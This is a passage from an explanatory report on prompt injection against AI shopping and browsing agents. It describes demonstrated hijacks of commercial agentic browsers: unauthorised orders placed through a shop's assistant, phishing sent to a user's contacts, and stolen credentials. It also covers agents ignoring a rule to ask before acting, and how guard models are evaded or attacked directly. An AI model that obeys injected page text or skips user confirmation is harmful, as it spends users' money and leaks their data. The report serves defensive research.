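Moving the model onto the user's own hardware wouldn't fix most of the weaknesses, although at least four of the five frameworks used hosted models in these tests. An app that can read the text the agent types will get the user's password wherever the model runs. Training the model to ignore hostile instructions wouldn't help either, because the attack works even when the model makes no mistake. The framework's developers would have to protect the channel that carries the typed text.

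For most shoppers, the charger seller is still a more likely threat than a malicious app, because the seller doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything. The malicious-app risk also applies less clearly to agents that come with the phone, since they don't depend on the debugging bridge, but they still have to read the seller's listing.

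## What has been demonstrated against released products and found on live websites?

Researchers have hijacked browsing agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and have found thousands of live web pages that contain instructions aimed at AI systems. But they have not documented a real shopper who lost money because of a marketplace listing.

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, usually on an account set up for the test. Hostile text on a live website shows that somebody is trying to influence AI systems, though not necessarily to steal anything. Confirming a loss would require evidence from a victim, such as an unwanted order and a record of what the agent read before placing it.

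### Atlas, Rufus and the Amazon order

The demonstration closest to the charger errand comes from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. It presented its research in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. One target was OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the researchers considered the best protected of the products they tested, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*.

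In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the researchers posted a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led Atlas to a website the researchers controlled, where it followed their instructions. It opened Amazon, where the user was signed in, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Then it stopped, because OpenAI had written a limit into Atlas's code that prevented it from clicking the final purchase button. Zenity spent a couple of days trying to get past this limit and failed.

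Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, can order whatever is in the cart. Zenity had Atlas ask Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus placed the order. The order was for a tablet, but Rufus said an Xbox would arrive on Monday. Rufus had received what looked like a normal request from a signed-in customer. NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* points out that nobody had hacked Rufus or given it a prompt injection.

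OpenAI's limit covered only clicking a button, but the user cares about whether an order is charged to their card. Blocking the button doesn't prevent the order if the agent can place it another way, such as by typing a request to a shop's AI assistant that can buy things. OpenAI could block conversations with Rufus, but other shops can add similar assistants at any time, and an agent with access to email could ask a person to place the order. A reliable limit has to apply at a point that every order passes through.

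The limit was still useful, because in a shop without an assistant like Rufus, the attack would probably have stopped with a tablet in the cart. But the new delivery address might have remained, and if the user later bought a $40 charger without checking the address, the charger would have gone to the attacker.

A written rule gave less protection than the limit in code. In Zenity's other attack on Atlas, the agent sent a phishing message to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. OpenAI's standing instructions required the model to ask the user before sending messages, but the injected text got it to send them without asking.

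Zenity calls these "zero-click" attacks because the user doesn't have to click on anything malicious, although the user must still give the agent a task that leads it to the hostile content.

The damage in this case happened on Amazon, but the hostile text came from elsewhere. Like a product review, the comment on X could be posted by anyone with an account, but it served mainly to send the agent to a website where the researchers could write whatever they liked. A charger seller may find it harder to send an agent to an outside site, since many marketplaces restrict such links. Wang and colleagues hijacked agents using only reviews and listings, but in a simulated shop.

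### What OpenAI fixed

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on January 11, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem. Zenity says there is no patch, because the weakness comes from the basic design of a browser that reads pages and acts on them. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. However, The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue". The spokesperson added that OpenAI would retire Atlas on August 9 and that its protections also covered browsing in the new ChatGPT app.

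Both accounts could be true, since an update might stop the attacks Zenity reported without stopping every attack of the same kind. Neither Zenity's post nor OpenAI's statement describes a retest, so it's unclear whether an agent in the ChatGPT app could still order through Rufus.

### The other browsers Zenity attacked

Zenity found more than 20 flaws across the five companies' products. The table lists the main results from Zenity's *0Click Exploits Against Agentic Browsers* and what is known of each company's response.

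| Product | What the attacker achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp; placed an Amazon order | OpenAI says it deployed an update |
| Claude in Chrome | Copied the user's Gmail; shared their whole Google Drive; took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic classified the reports as "informative" |
| Perplexity Comet | Read files on the user's computer; took over their password manager; gained control of the computer | Perplexity blocked access to local files, but Zenity got around the block twice |
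| Gemini in Chrome | Gained control of the user's computer; deleted servers in their Amazon cloud account | Zenity reported the problem to Google and mentions no fix |
| Copilot in Edge | Corrupted a database on the user's computer; obtained their browsing history | Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft and mentions no fix |

These are all hybrid agents, and several of the attacks depended on the browser running on the user's own machine. Comet, for instance, gave the attacker control of the computer by opening the local page of a tool that ran models through Ollama. In the OpenClaw attack, a website had to break into a local server, but here the agent opened the local tool itself.

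The attack on Claude in Chrome began with one malicious email and a request to summarize the inbox. Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, so it must have tested older models than Anthropic offers now.

Zenity also planted false entries in the browser's history, which some agents read for information about the user. These entries stayed until the user cleared the history, and Zenity says they could bias the agent's recommendations. A charger seller who did this could make the agent treat the seller's brand as one the user already prefers. But the seller would first have to get the user or the agent to click a link, and a listing might not allow links.

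Zenity doesn't report how many times it tried each attack or how often it succeeded, so its results can't be turned into attack success rates. It also sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results and has little reason to publish attacks that failed. In a recap of the Black Hat conference, Zenity (2026) announced both this research and a $125 million funding round. This commercial interest isn't a reason to dismiss the demonstrations, especially since OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report and Perplexity changed its product.

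### Tests by LayerX, Guardio and academic researchers

LayerX obtained login credentials from all six products it tested: Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent visited a malicious page that presented its task as a game, then opened the user's private code repository, copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker. None of the agents flagged this as a violation of its rules. The test used a harmless text file, so nobody lost anything.

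According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Anthropic tried to fix its extension and failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies didn't reply. News of the attack appeared in June 2026, but eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* dates the disclosure to October 30, 2025. The "six out of six" result therefore applies to the versions LayerX tested, at least one of which was out of date by the time most people heard about the attack. LayerX also sells browser security and advertises its platform alongside *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (Noa, 2026).

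In an older demonstration, researchers at Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, built a fake Walmart website and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet handed over the payment details and completed the purchase, even though the site had an odd logo and the wrong web address. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes this test separately from the one that used hidden instructions, so a fraudster with a convincing enough shop may not need an injection.

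Academic researchers, who have less commercial interest in the results, have found similar weaknesses. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, examined seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026, including Atlas, Comet, Claude and Gemini in Chrome. The researchers built a working attack on Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in three others. They also describe how an advertisement in a separate frame could use the agent to steal content from the page around it, which the browser would normally prevent. On a marketplace, that content might include the user's order history. If Dejan is right that Chrome leaves the contents of such frames out of what Gemini reads, this attack shouldn't work there.

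*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* examines scams originally designed to fool people, as well as attacks aimed at language models. It lists 20 attacks, of which the researchers implemented 18. They found that 10 older web threats can return when an agent does the browsing, often in a stronger form. The paper describes the agent as a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its user's authority on an attacker's behalf. The agent can't distinguish a step in its task from a step in a scam.

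The researchers repeated 14 of the attacks on four major models from several companies and found that they worked on those models too. They group the agents' mistakes into five major failure modes and conclude that agentic browsers need a new architecture. The results are good evidence that the problem affects more than one company's models, but they don't show how often a given scam would succeed.

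### Instructions already on the web

To find out how common injections are outside the laboratory, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to websites. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. More than half were not injections, and some of these came from tutorials or news articles about the subject. After checking, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

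That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Website operators wrote 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for other people, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. So nearly one in five came from someone in roughly the position of our charger seller or a reviewer. The 17.6% includes job adverts as well as listings, so the number aimed at shopping agents could be much smaller.

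The researchers then added injections found through two internet-scanning services, Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387. They sorted these by apparent purpose, sometimes giving one injection more than one label:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce junk
- 4,093 tried to stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material
- 3,096 tried to make bots reveal themselves
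- 1,521 tried to improve a reputation, including 1,040 that promoted content or a product
- 13 tried to extract confidential data

The remaining 2,632 had no clear purpose beyond overriding the model's instructions. None of the categories covers making a purchase or a payment. Many of the people who wrote these injections seem to want to keep AI scrapers away rather than rob shoppers. The promotional injections are the closest to what a dishonest seller would write.

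About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. A marketplace seller can't write these headers. In all, 87% of the injections were invisible to a person looking at the page.

Among the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Injections were generally less common on popular websites, but shopping was one of a few categories with higher rates even among some highly ranked sites.

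The 12,075 injections in Common Crawl are a minimum. The search could miss commands in other languages, disguised wording, pages behind a login and text that a website shows only to AI agents. It would also miss most lures, which contain none of the telltale phrases. The number may have grown since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite an analysis by Google that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

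An injected instruction on a page does harm only if an agent follows it. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarize pages containing such instructions, the models seldom followed them.

### The websites that asked agents for money

Zscaler, another security company, found live websites that were clearly trying to get money or trust from agents. One posed as the documentation for a Python library. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that it contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a fake $3 licence key, which would supposedly fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. SC Media adds that Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories tied to similar websites, which asked for small payments for services such as market analyses and settling copyright disputes.

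Zscaler built its own agent with web browsing and payment tools and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four models (about 15%) made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That percentage doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed. The agent had considerable freedom to choose its tools, whereas a shopping agent that must ask before paying would give the user a chance to refuse.

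A payment of a few dollars could go through unnoticed. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. An extra $3 on the charger errand would still be within the user's limit.

The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but these don't show that any agent fell for the scam. The website also asked human visitors to pay for a key, so a person might have sent the money. None of the payments matched the 0.0012 ether that the site requested, so they may have come from another fraud or from the attacker's own funds. Cryptocurrency ledgers record the amount and the two addresses, but not whether a person or an AI agent decided to pay. To establish that an agent was the victim, investigators would need something like a log showing that the agent opened the page, and a matching payment shortly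 afterwards.

Zscaler also found a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site instructed agents to treat it as genuine. In Zscaler's tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the site legitimate when they had no trusted reference, but no model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. The same approach might help agents detect fake shops, although they would need a way to identify the real shop.

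### No documented marketplace victim

Some incident records overstate the evidence of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Zscaler's findings, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), says that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, but the payments into the wallet are unexplained and don't establish this. Another entry, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), says that flaws Zenity demonstrated in a staged attack caused "significant harm" to users. Neither entry is a confirmed case of harm, and the monitor labels both summaries as AI-generated.

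PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026) notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation. None of Zenity, LayerX, Guardio, Zscaler, or Khodayari and colleagues identifies a real user whose agent lost them money because of a marketplace listing, review or advertisement.

Such losses could still be happening without anyone recognizing them. If a listing steers an agent into buying a charger that doesn't fit, the marketplace receives what looks like a normal order from the user's account. The user will probably return the charger and blame the agent for choosing badly, or themselves for trusting it. A seller who deliberately misled the agent would have no reason to disclose it.

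## Can hostile content be detected or hidden before the agent acts on it?

Software can detect or hide many hostile instructions before an agent acts on them, but those in product descriptions are harder to handle. Detectors that do well on familiar attacks often miss new ones. Hiding the text works even against unrecognized attacks, but an agent choosing a product, such as a charger, needs some of the information in the sellers' descriptions.

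### How guard models work

A guard model is a separate AI model that inspects content or proposed actions for signs of an attack. Developers usually train one by having another AI model write attacks, inserting them into ordinary pages, and showing the guard both altered and clean pages, each labeled with the right answer.

Perplexity has published a detector called BrowseSafe, trained on about 11,000 pages (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). Its developers found that models trained on simple examples just memorized words common in attacks, so they added harmless material that resembles an attack, such as hidden form fields and text meant for screen readers. Across more than 20 models, average detection accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages without such material to 81.2% on pages with three pieces of it.

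BrowseSafe scans whatever the browser returns before the agent can use it. It splits a long page into pieces, checks them in parallel and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. The agent then gets a short note instead of the page, so it can try something else.

*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the guard in parallel with the agent. Both models receive the page's text and a screenshot. While the agent chooses its next action, the guard checks the page for an injection. If the guard finds none, the software carries out the action. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve the action first. The agent still reads any hostile text on the page.

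In *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then trained a smaller guard on far more data, about 177,000 examples, some of which had attacks in product descriptions on simulated shops. They added two further stages of training. In one, the pages also contained messages aimed at the guard, since an attacker who expects a guard can write to it as well as to the agent. In the other, an automated attacker kept rewriting attacks that the guard had caught, and the guard trained on the versions that got through.

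### Unfamiliar attacks

BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks in its developers' own test. The developers also retrained it several times, leaving out one kind of example each time, to test it on unfamiliar examples. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Its normal score was 0.905. It scored slightly higher on unfamiliar websites (0.935), but lower on unfamiliar types of attack (0.863) and lowest when attacks appeared in unfamiliar parts of the page (0.788).

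It did much worse on other researchers' attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each guard caught in Cao and colleagues' comparison. The first column of results comes from their own test pages and the others from four older collections.

| Guard | Cao and colleagues' pages | Pop-ups | Elements that steal personal data | Visual injections | Forum and code-site posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
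| BrowseSafe | 19.4% | 0% | 94.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 78.4% | 37.6% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 85.2% | 76.1% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WARD, 2 billion | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BrowseSafe reads only text, so it can't find an instruction that appears only in the screenshot. This probably explains some of its zero scores. WebAgentGuard reads screenshots too, and it caught at least 96.8% of the attacks in its developers' test, so its lower scores here must have another cause. Its training attacks were general-purpose instructions placed at random points on a page, which may have prepared it poorly for attacks that fit the surrounding content.

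WARD's results are impressive for such small models, but most of these attacks had fixed wording. Cao and colleagues also gave an automated attacker up to ten attempts per page. It got past the 0.8-billion-parameter version on 5.6% of pages and the 2-billion version on 3.1%. Without the last stage of training, the smaller version failed on 28.75% of pages. The test somewhat favored WARD because the same attacker had helped train it. In another test, a different attacker rewrote injections for text tasks such as answering questions and summarizing. About 3% of its attacks got past WARD, compared with 92% for two older detectors.

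A seller who can edit a listing every day could easily make more than ten attempts. Further revision might get past WARD more often, as it did with the agents in *BrowseSafe++*.

An attacker can also target the guard, because it is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text. Chen and colleagues added a simple instruction addressed to the guard to hostile pages and found that WebAgentGuard mostly caught these pages at least as often as without it. Cao and colleagues wrote more convincing messages, and the 4-billion-parameter version of WebAgentGuard's detection rate for pop-ups fell from 37.6% to as little as 2.5%. WARD caught every attack in the same test.

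A charger seller's attack would probably be the kind that is hardest to detect. In BrowseSafe's benchmark, models were better at finding attacks in hidden parts of a page than in visible text rewritten to fit its surroundings. Their average accuracy was 84.9% when the attack used blunt commands and 74.6% when it read like ordinary content. A review claiming that a newer charger has replaced this one is visible, fits the page and contains no suspicious command. If the seller only misstated the wattage, a detector would have nothing to flag.

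### Can a phone run the guard too?

A fully local agent needs enough memory for both the guard and the agent's own model. The memory figures below assume two bytes per parameter, which is common for uncompressed models. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut the figures by three-quarters, but none of these studies tested whether compression weakens detection.

| Guard | Parameters | Memory needed | Time per check |
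|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 30 billion | About 60 GB | Under 1 second |
| WebAgentGuard | 4 or 8 billion | About 8 or 16 GB | 2.15 or 3.24 seconds |
| WARD | 0.8 or 2 billion | About 1.6 or 4 GB | 2.24 or 2.37 seconds |

BrowseSafe is fast because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but the device still has to store all 30 billion, which rules out most phones. WARD's smaller version could fit on a phone, even alongside another small model.

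The times for WARD and WebAgentGuard were measured on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 140 GB of memory. They also depend on the software. Cao and colleagues measured WebAgentGuard at 8.81 and 10.03 seconds on the same type of chip, three to four times its developers' figures. At the developers' speed, the guard finishes before the agent has chosen an action, but at the slower speed the agent often has to wait.

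Both teams say that a guard running in parallel adds no delay, but in their tests the guard had its own powerful chip and the agent's model ran on a provider's servers. On a phone, the two models would share one processor and battery, so checking a page would slow the agent down. A phone could run the guard only when a new page loads, but it would then have to detect later changes to the page.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a very small guard model, with at most 86 million parameters. In BrowseSafe's tests, it took 0.19 seconds on an ordinary processor but caught only about 22% of the attacks.

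### The cost of false alarms

A guard checks every step, so even rare mistakes add up over a task. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless steps, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the charger errand takes 16 steps and the guard flags 1% of harmless ones, the chance that it interrupts the errand is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. BrowseSafe uses a threshold meant to produce a 1% false alarm rate, but its reported scores imply about 1.7% on the test pages. At that rate, the guard would interrupt 24% of such errands.

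WARD wrongly flagged 0.20% to 0.35% of steps when it ran beside agents on 802 ordinary web tasks. If errors are independent across steps, it would interrupt 3% to 5.5% of 16-step errands. The larger WebAgentGuard flagged 11.6% to 13.6% of steps in the same comparison, which would interrupt nearly nine in ten such errands.

In practice, a guard's mistakes aren't independent. If something on a product page triggers a false alarm, the guard will probably flag every step the agent takes there. False alarms would then affect fewer errands, but the user might see several in a row. Chen and colleagues tried asking the user only the first time the guard flagged a harmless page. This recovered part of the task success lost with WebAgentGuard. The loss had been greater on shopping tasks than on map tasks because shopping took more steps.

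False alarms will also far outnumber real attacks if attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one web page in 124,000. At that frequency, a guard with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,240 pages for every page that contained an injection. BrowseSafe would miss roughly one injection in six. The web page count was a minimum, and attacks may be much more common on marketplaces. But a user who sees hundreds of mistaken warnings for each real one will soon learn to approve them without reading.

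A dishonest seller might exploit false alarms. BrowseSafe blocks a whole page when one piece of it looks malicious, so the seller could post a suspicious review under a competitor's charger in the hope that guards will steer agents away from that page.

### The Cognitive Firewall

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, divide the checking between the user's device and the cloud. Both work at eBay, which has an obvious interest in the problem. Their system has three stages:

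1. A filter in the browser looks for text that a person couldn't see, such as transparent or off-screen text, and blocks the page if it finds any.
2. A larger model in the cloud receives the remaining text, looks for signs of manipulation and plans the agent's actions.
3. Ordinary code on the device checks each planned request against a list of permitted websites, and blocks changes if the user only asked for information.

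Lan and Kaul tested the system on 678 attacks and 322 harmless samples. The first filter, which runs on the device, blocked 89 attacks (13.1%). Hidden text appeared in 240 of the attacks, and at least 151 of those passed this filter. The cloud model stopped another 323 attacks, and the final check stopped 259 more. Six attacks (0.88%) succeeded. The system also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks.

The first filter took an average of 0.06 milliseconds. The design includes Gemini Nano, but a model with 3.25 billion parameters could not process a page that quickly, so the measured filter presumably relied almost entirely on simple rules. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what a small model on the device could detect.

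This arrangement gives up much of the privacy of a local agent. The first filter searches for hidden text but does not remove personal details, so a signed-in page that passes may carry the user's name, address and order history to the cloud. Mainly the blocked pages stay on the device. But the cloud stage may not always be necessary. Lan and Kaul's prototype used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop, though more slowly than on their server.

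A hostile charger description would reach the cloud model because it is visible text. When Lan and Kaul wrapped harmful instructions in polite business language, that model caught 39% of them and the final check caught another 59%. That check would not catch a recommendation for the wrong charger, because the purchase takes place on a permitted website and the user did ask the agent to buy something.

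### Prismata

Other designs use the structure of the page to separate trusted from untrusted content. They only need to determine who supplied a sentence and what it should be able to affect, not whether it is malicious.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of software between the browser and the agent. This layer sorts each page's content by four kinds of author: the site's developer, its users, outside parties such as advertisers, and "hosted parties", which include marketplace sellers.

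A language model first uses only the user's request to determine which kinds of content the task needs. For the charger errand, it would presumably keep sellers' descriptions and reviews but drop advertisements.

Prismata next checks everything the agent could click or fill in. A web page is a tree, in which a button sits inside a box, which sits inside a larger section, and so on up to the page itself. For each button, Prismata gives a model only the user's request and this chain of containers, and the model decides whether the request requires the button. An instruction in a review can't influence the decision about the account settings button, because the review isn't in that button's chain.

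Prismata then works down the tree from the top to label who wrote each part. It labels a container before revealing anything inside it, and nothing inside can be more trusted than the container. For example, once it identifies a "Customer reviews" box, it treats everything inside as users' content.

Finally, ordinary code removes the parts that the task doesn't need. If the task needs text written by strangers, the code leaves it readable but stops the agent from clicking on it. If the agent tries to use a disabled button, the code rejects the action.

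Attackers could still affect a label if their text lay in a button's chain with no earlier clue about who wrote it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases in 5,664 pages and found 94, mostly ordinary links, among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content (about 0.1%). This low rate is encouraging, but language models did the labelling, and an attacker who knows of such a case will target it.

Prismata cut the average attack success rate against an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the defence lowered the agent's task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, a drop of about one-ninth. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it.

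All of the main attacks were pop-ups, which suited the defence. Prismata can delete a pop-up advertisement because an agent hardly ever needs one, but it has to leave a seller's description in place. Villa and colleagues also ran a smaller test that included an attempt to change the email address on a user's account. That attack had worked only once in 21 tries without Prismata, so stopping it is weak evidence that Prismata works. Prismata also works only on text, and an agent that reads screenshots would need an equivalent way to cover parts of the image.

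### Untrusted Content Masking

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide untrusted text from the agent even when the task requires that text. The agent sees a numbered placeholder in place of each description or review.

To learn something from a hidden description, the agent sends a question to an isolated model and specifies the form of the answer, which can be a yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or one option from a list. The isolated model reads the description and answers, and the software passes on the answer only if it has the right form. For the charger, the agent might ask for the wattage as a number between 0 and 300 and receive "100". An instruction to buy three chargers could not get through, because the software would reject any answer that isn't a number in that range.

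This protects the agent's instructions much better than a warning does, since it holds even if the attacker completely controls the isolated model. But the model's answers can still be false. An injection could make it report 100 watts for a 30-watt charger, and so could an ordinary lie in the listing. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe how an attacker could get an agent to pick the wrong item from a list of untrusted candidates, which is what a dishonest seller wants. They suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating several matches as a sign of tampering. That might work when the user wants one particular file, but dozens of chargers can legitimately match the same request.

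Hiding untrusted content didn't reduce task success for any of the three agents tested on ten simulated websites, including a shop, but it raised the typical cost of a task by 5% to 84%. Four types of task on a code-hosting site needed free text, such as a contributor's name, so the user could approve an isolated model's exact answer before the agent saw it.

Nikolić and colleagues strengthened 12 older attacks and ran them against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a written warning, and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately labelled one hostile element as trusted, the success rate with masking rose to 6%. The samples were small, but a single labelling mistake seems to remove most of masking's advantage over a written warning.

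The safest source of labels for untrusted content is the website's owner. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to label the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. They also tested a model that suggests the rules. Software first removes all the text from the page so that an attacker's words can't influence the model. On Booking.com, the model missed about 7% of the element groups it should have hidden, and a single missed group could be every seller's description. About 17% of the groups it did hide were trusted content.

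### INTACT

Iqbal (2026) observes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that browsers already limit what each part of a page can do. A paragraph can't submit a form, whatever its text says, but that text can lead an agent to submit one. Iqbal's system, INTACT, is meant to apply the same limits to the agent.

INTACT records which script created or changed each element on a page. A site may load an advertiser's script that writes a button directly into the site's own page, and the browser then treats the button as the site's. On 1,270 real home pages, the browser's usual records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed. Hiding unrelated frames from the agent, as Chrome does, would miss these elements too.

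The agent's model then selects the relevant part of the page and processes it one element at a time. When the model evaluates whether to click a button, its input includes the user's request, that button and a short log of earlier actions, but no text from other elements. Ordinary code allows only actions that the element supports and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party.

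Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with added attacks. INTACT included the attacker's step in its plan for 12.8% of the attacks, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The user would still have to approve the step in each of those cases. Examining elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It also takes many calls to the model, which would be slow on a phone, although some could run in parallel on faster hardware.

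### A seller's description in all three designs

None of these evaluations focused on a description that a marketplace serves from its own database. The table shows how each design's rules would apply to that case.

| | Prismata | Untrusted Content Masking | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels the description | A language model, using clues in the page's structure | The marketplace, or a model that sees the page without its text | Nobody; the software tracks scripts and frames |
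| Does it count as third-party? | Yes, as a hosted party's content | Yes, if the labels mark it as untrusted | No, because the marketplace serves it |
| Can the agent compare products? | Yes, by reading the descriptions | Yes, through short answers | Only to a limited extent |

Prismata would probably stop a charger's description from getting the agent to change the user's email address, because buying a charger doesn't require the account settings. It would not stop the description from persuading the agent to buy that charger. Villa and colleagues exclude such attacks and leave them to the model's judgment and the marketplace's moderators. Prismata could also have trouble with search results, where a product's title is often both the seller's text and the link to the listing. If Prismata labels the whole link as the seller's, the agent can read about the charger but can't open its page.

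Untrusted Content Masking gives the seller less opportunity to persuade the agent, because the agent never reads the seller's description. But someone has to decide that the description is untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues count "official product listings and descriptions" as trusted and third-party listings as untrusted. A large marketplace sells its own goods beside other people's, often on pages that look the same, so it would have to label each description according to who wrote it, which it already knows.

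INTACT assumes that whatever the site sends is honest. It gives a description from the marketplace's own servers the same trust as the "Buy" button, and wouldn't ask for consent just because a seller wrote the text. INTACT would still help a little, because the description can't affect the separate decision about the button. The seller has a better opportunity earlier, when the model reads whole blocks of text to choose which part of the page to work on. Iqbal notes that hostile text can influence this choice, but classes that as a failure to complete the task rather than a breach of security, even though a seller on a page of competing chargers only wants to be chosen.

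All three designs would work better if marketplaces labelled sellers' text themselves. OpenAI has asked website owners to add accessibility labels to help its Atlas browser, though not to mark who wrote what. Chrome advises sites that use WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets websites offer functions for agents to call, to mark function results that contain untrusted content. A marketplace that offered product search through WebMCP could mark every seller's title and description.

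Marking text helps only if the agent's software acts on the mark, such as by hiding the text or restricting the agent's next action. Telling the model about the mark achieved little in Xu and colleagues' CapLite tests.

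## Can an agent's actions be limited so that a successful injection does little harm?

Limits on an agent's actions can prevent much of the harm from an injection, and some limits hold even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. They work best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do. But a request such as "Buy a laptop charger for at most $45" leaves the agent to decide which charger to buy, which is the choice a dishonest seller most wants to influence.

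Limits on an agent's actions assume that some hostile text will get past detectors and masking and influence the model. If the agent has no way to change the delivery address, even a persuasive malicious review can't make it do so. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes Google's Chrome guidance to developers, which similarly warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself, because a language model's behaviour is probabilistic.

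### Chrome's action checks and site limits

In Chrome's auto browse, one model reads web pages and proposes each action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks it (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered page content, so text in a hostile review can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and gives the planning model feedback. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

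On the charger errand, the critic should reject a change to the account's email address, because buying a charger doesn't require that change. But it would probably approve the purchase of a charger that doesn't fit, because the user asked for a charger. To catch that mistake, it would need the charger's specifications, which come from the seller. Keeping page content away from the critic protects it from manipulation but also prevents it from checking most facts about the product.

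Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function that never sees untrusted content decides which sites the task needs, and Chrome hides frames belonging to any other site from the agent. When the model writes a web address itself, a further check allows only known public addresses, because an attacker could use a made-up address to send out private data. The first released version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Other browsers may be much less strict, since University of Washington researchers found widely varying designs among the seven they examined.

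These limits should stop instructions injected in a review from making the agent open the user's email, unless the task requires email, perhaps to find the laptop's model number. But like Chrome's origin tags, they can't distinguish the seller's content from the marketplace's own.

Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker writes that before a purchase, payment or message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to finish the step. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes Chrome as requiring explicit approval for such actions, but Parker's wording is probably more exact. Code can compare an address with a list of banks, but recognizing that a particular click will complete a purchase may take a model, which can make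 mistakes. A check on clicks could also miss an order that the agent places another way, as Atlas did through Amazon's Rufus.

### What Google has published about the results

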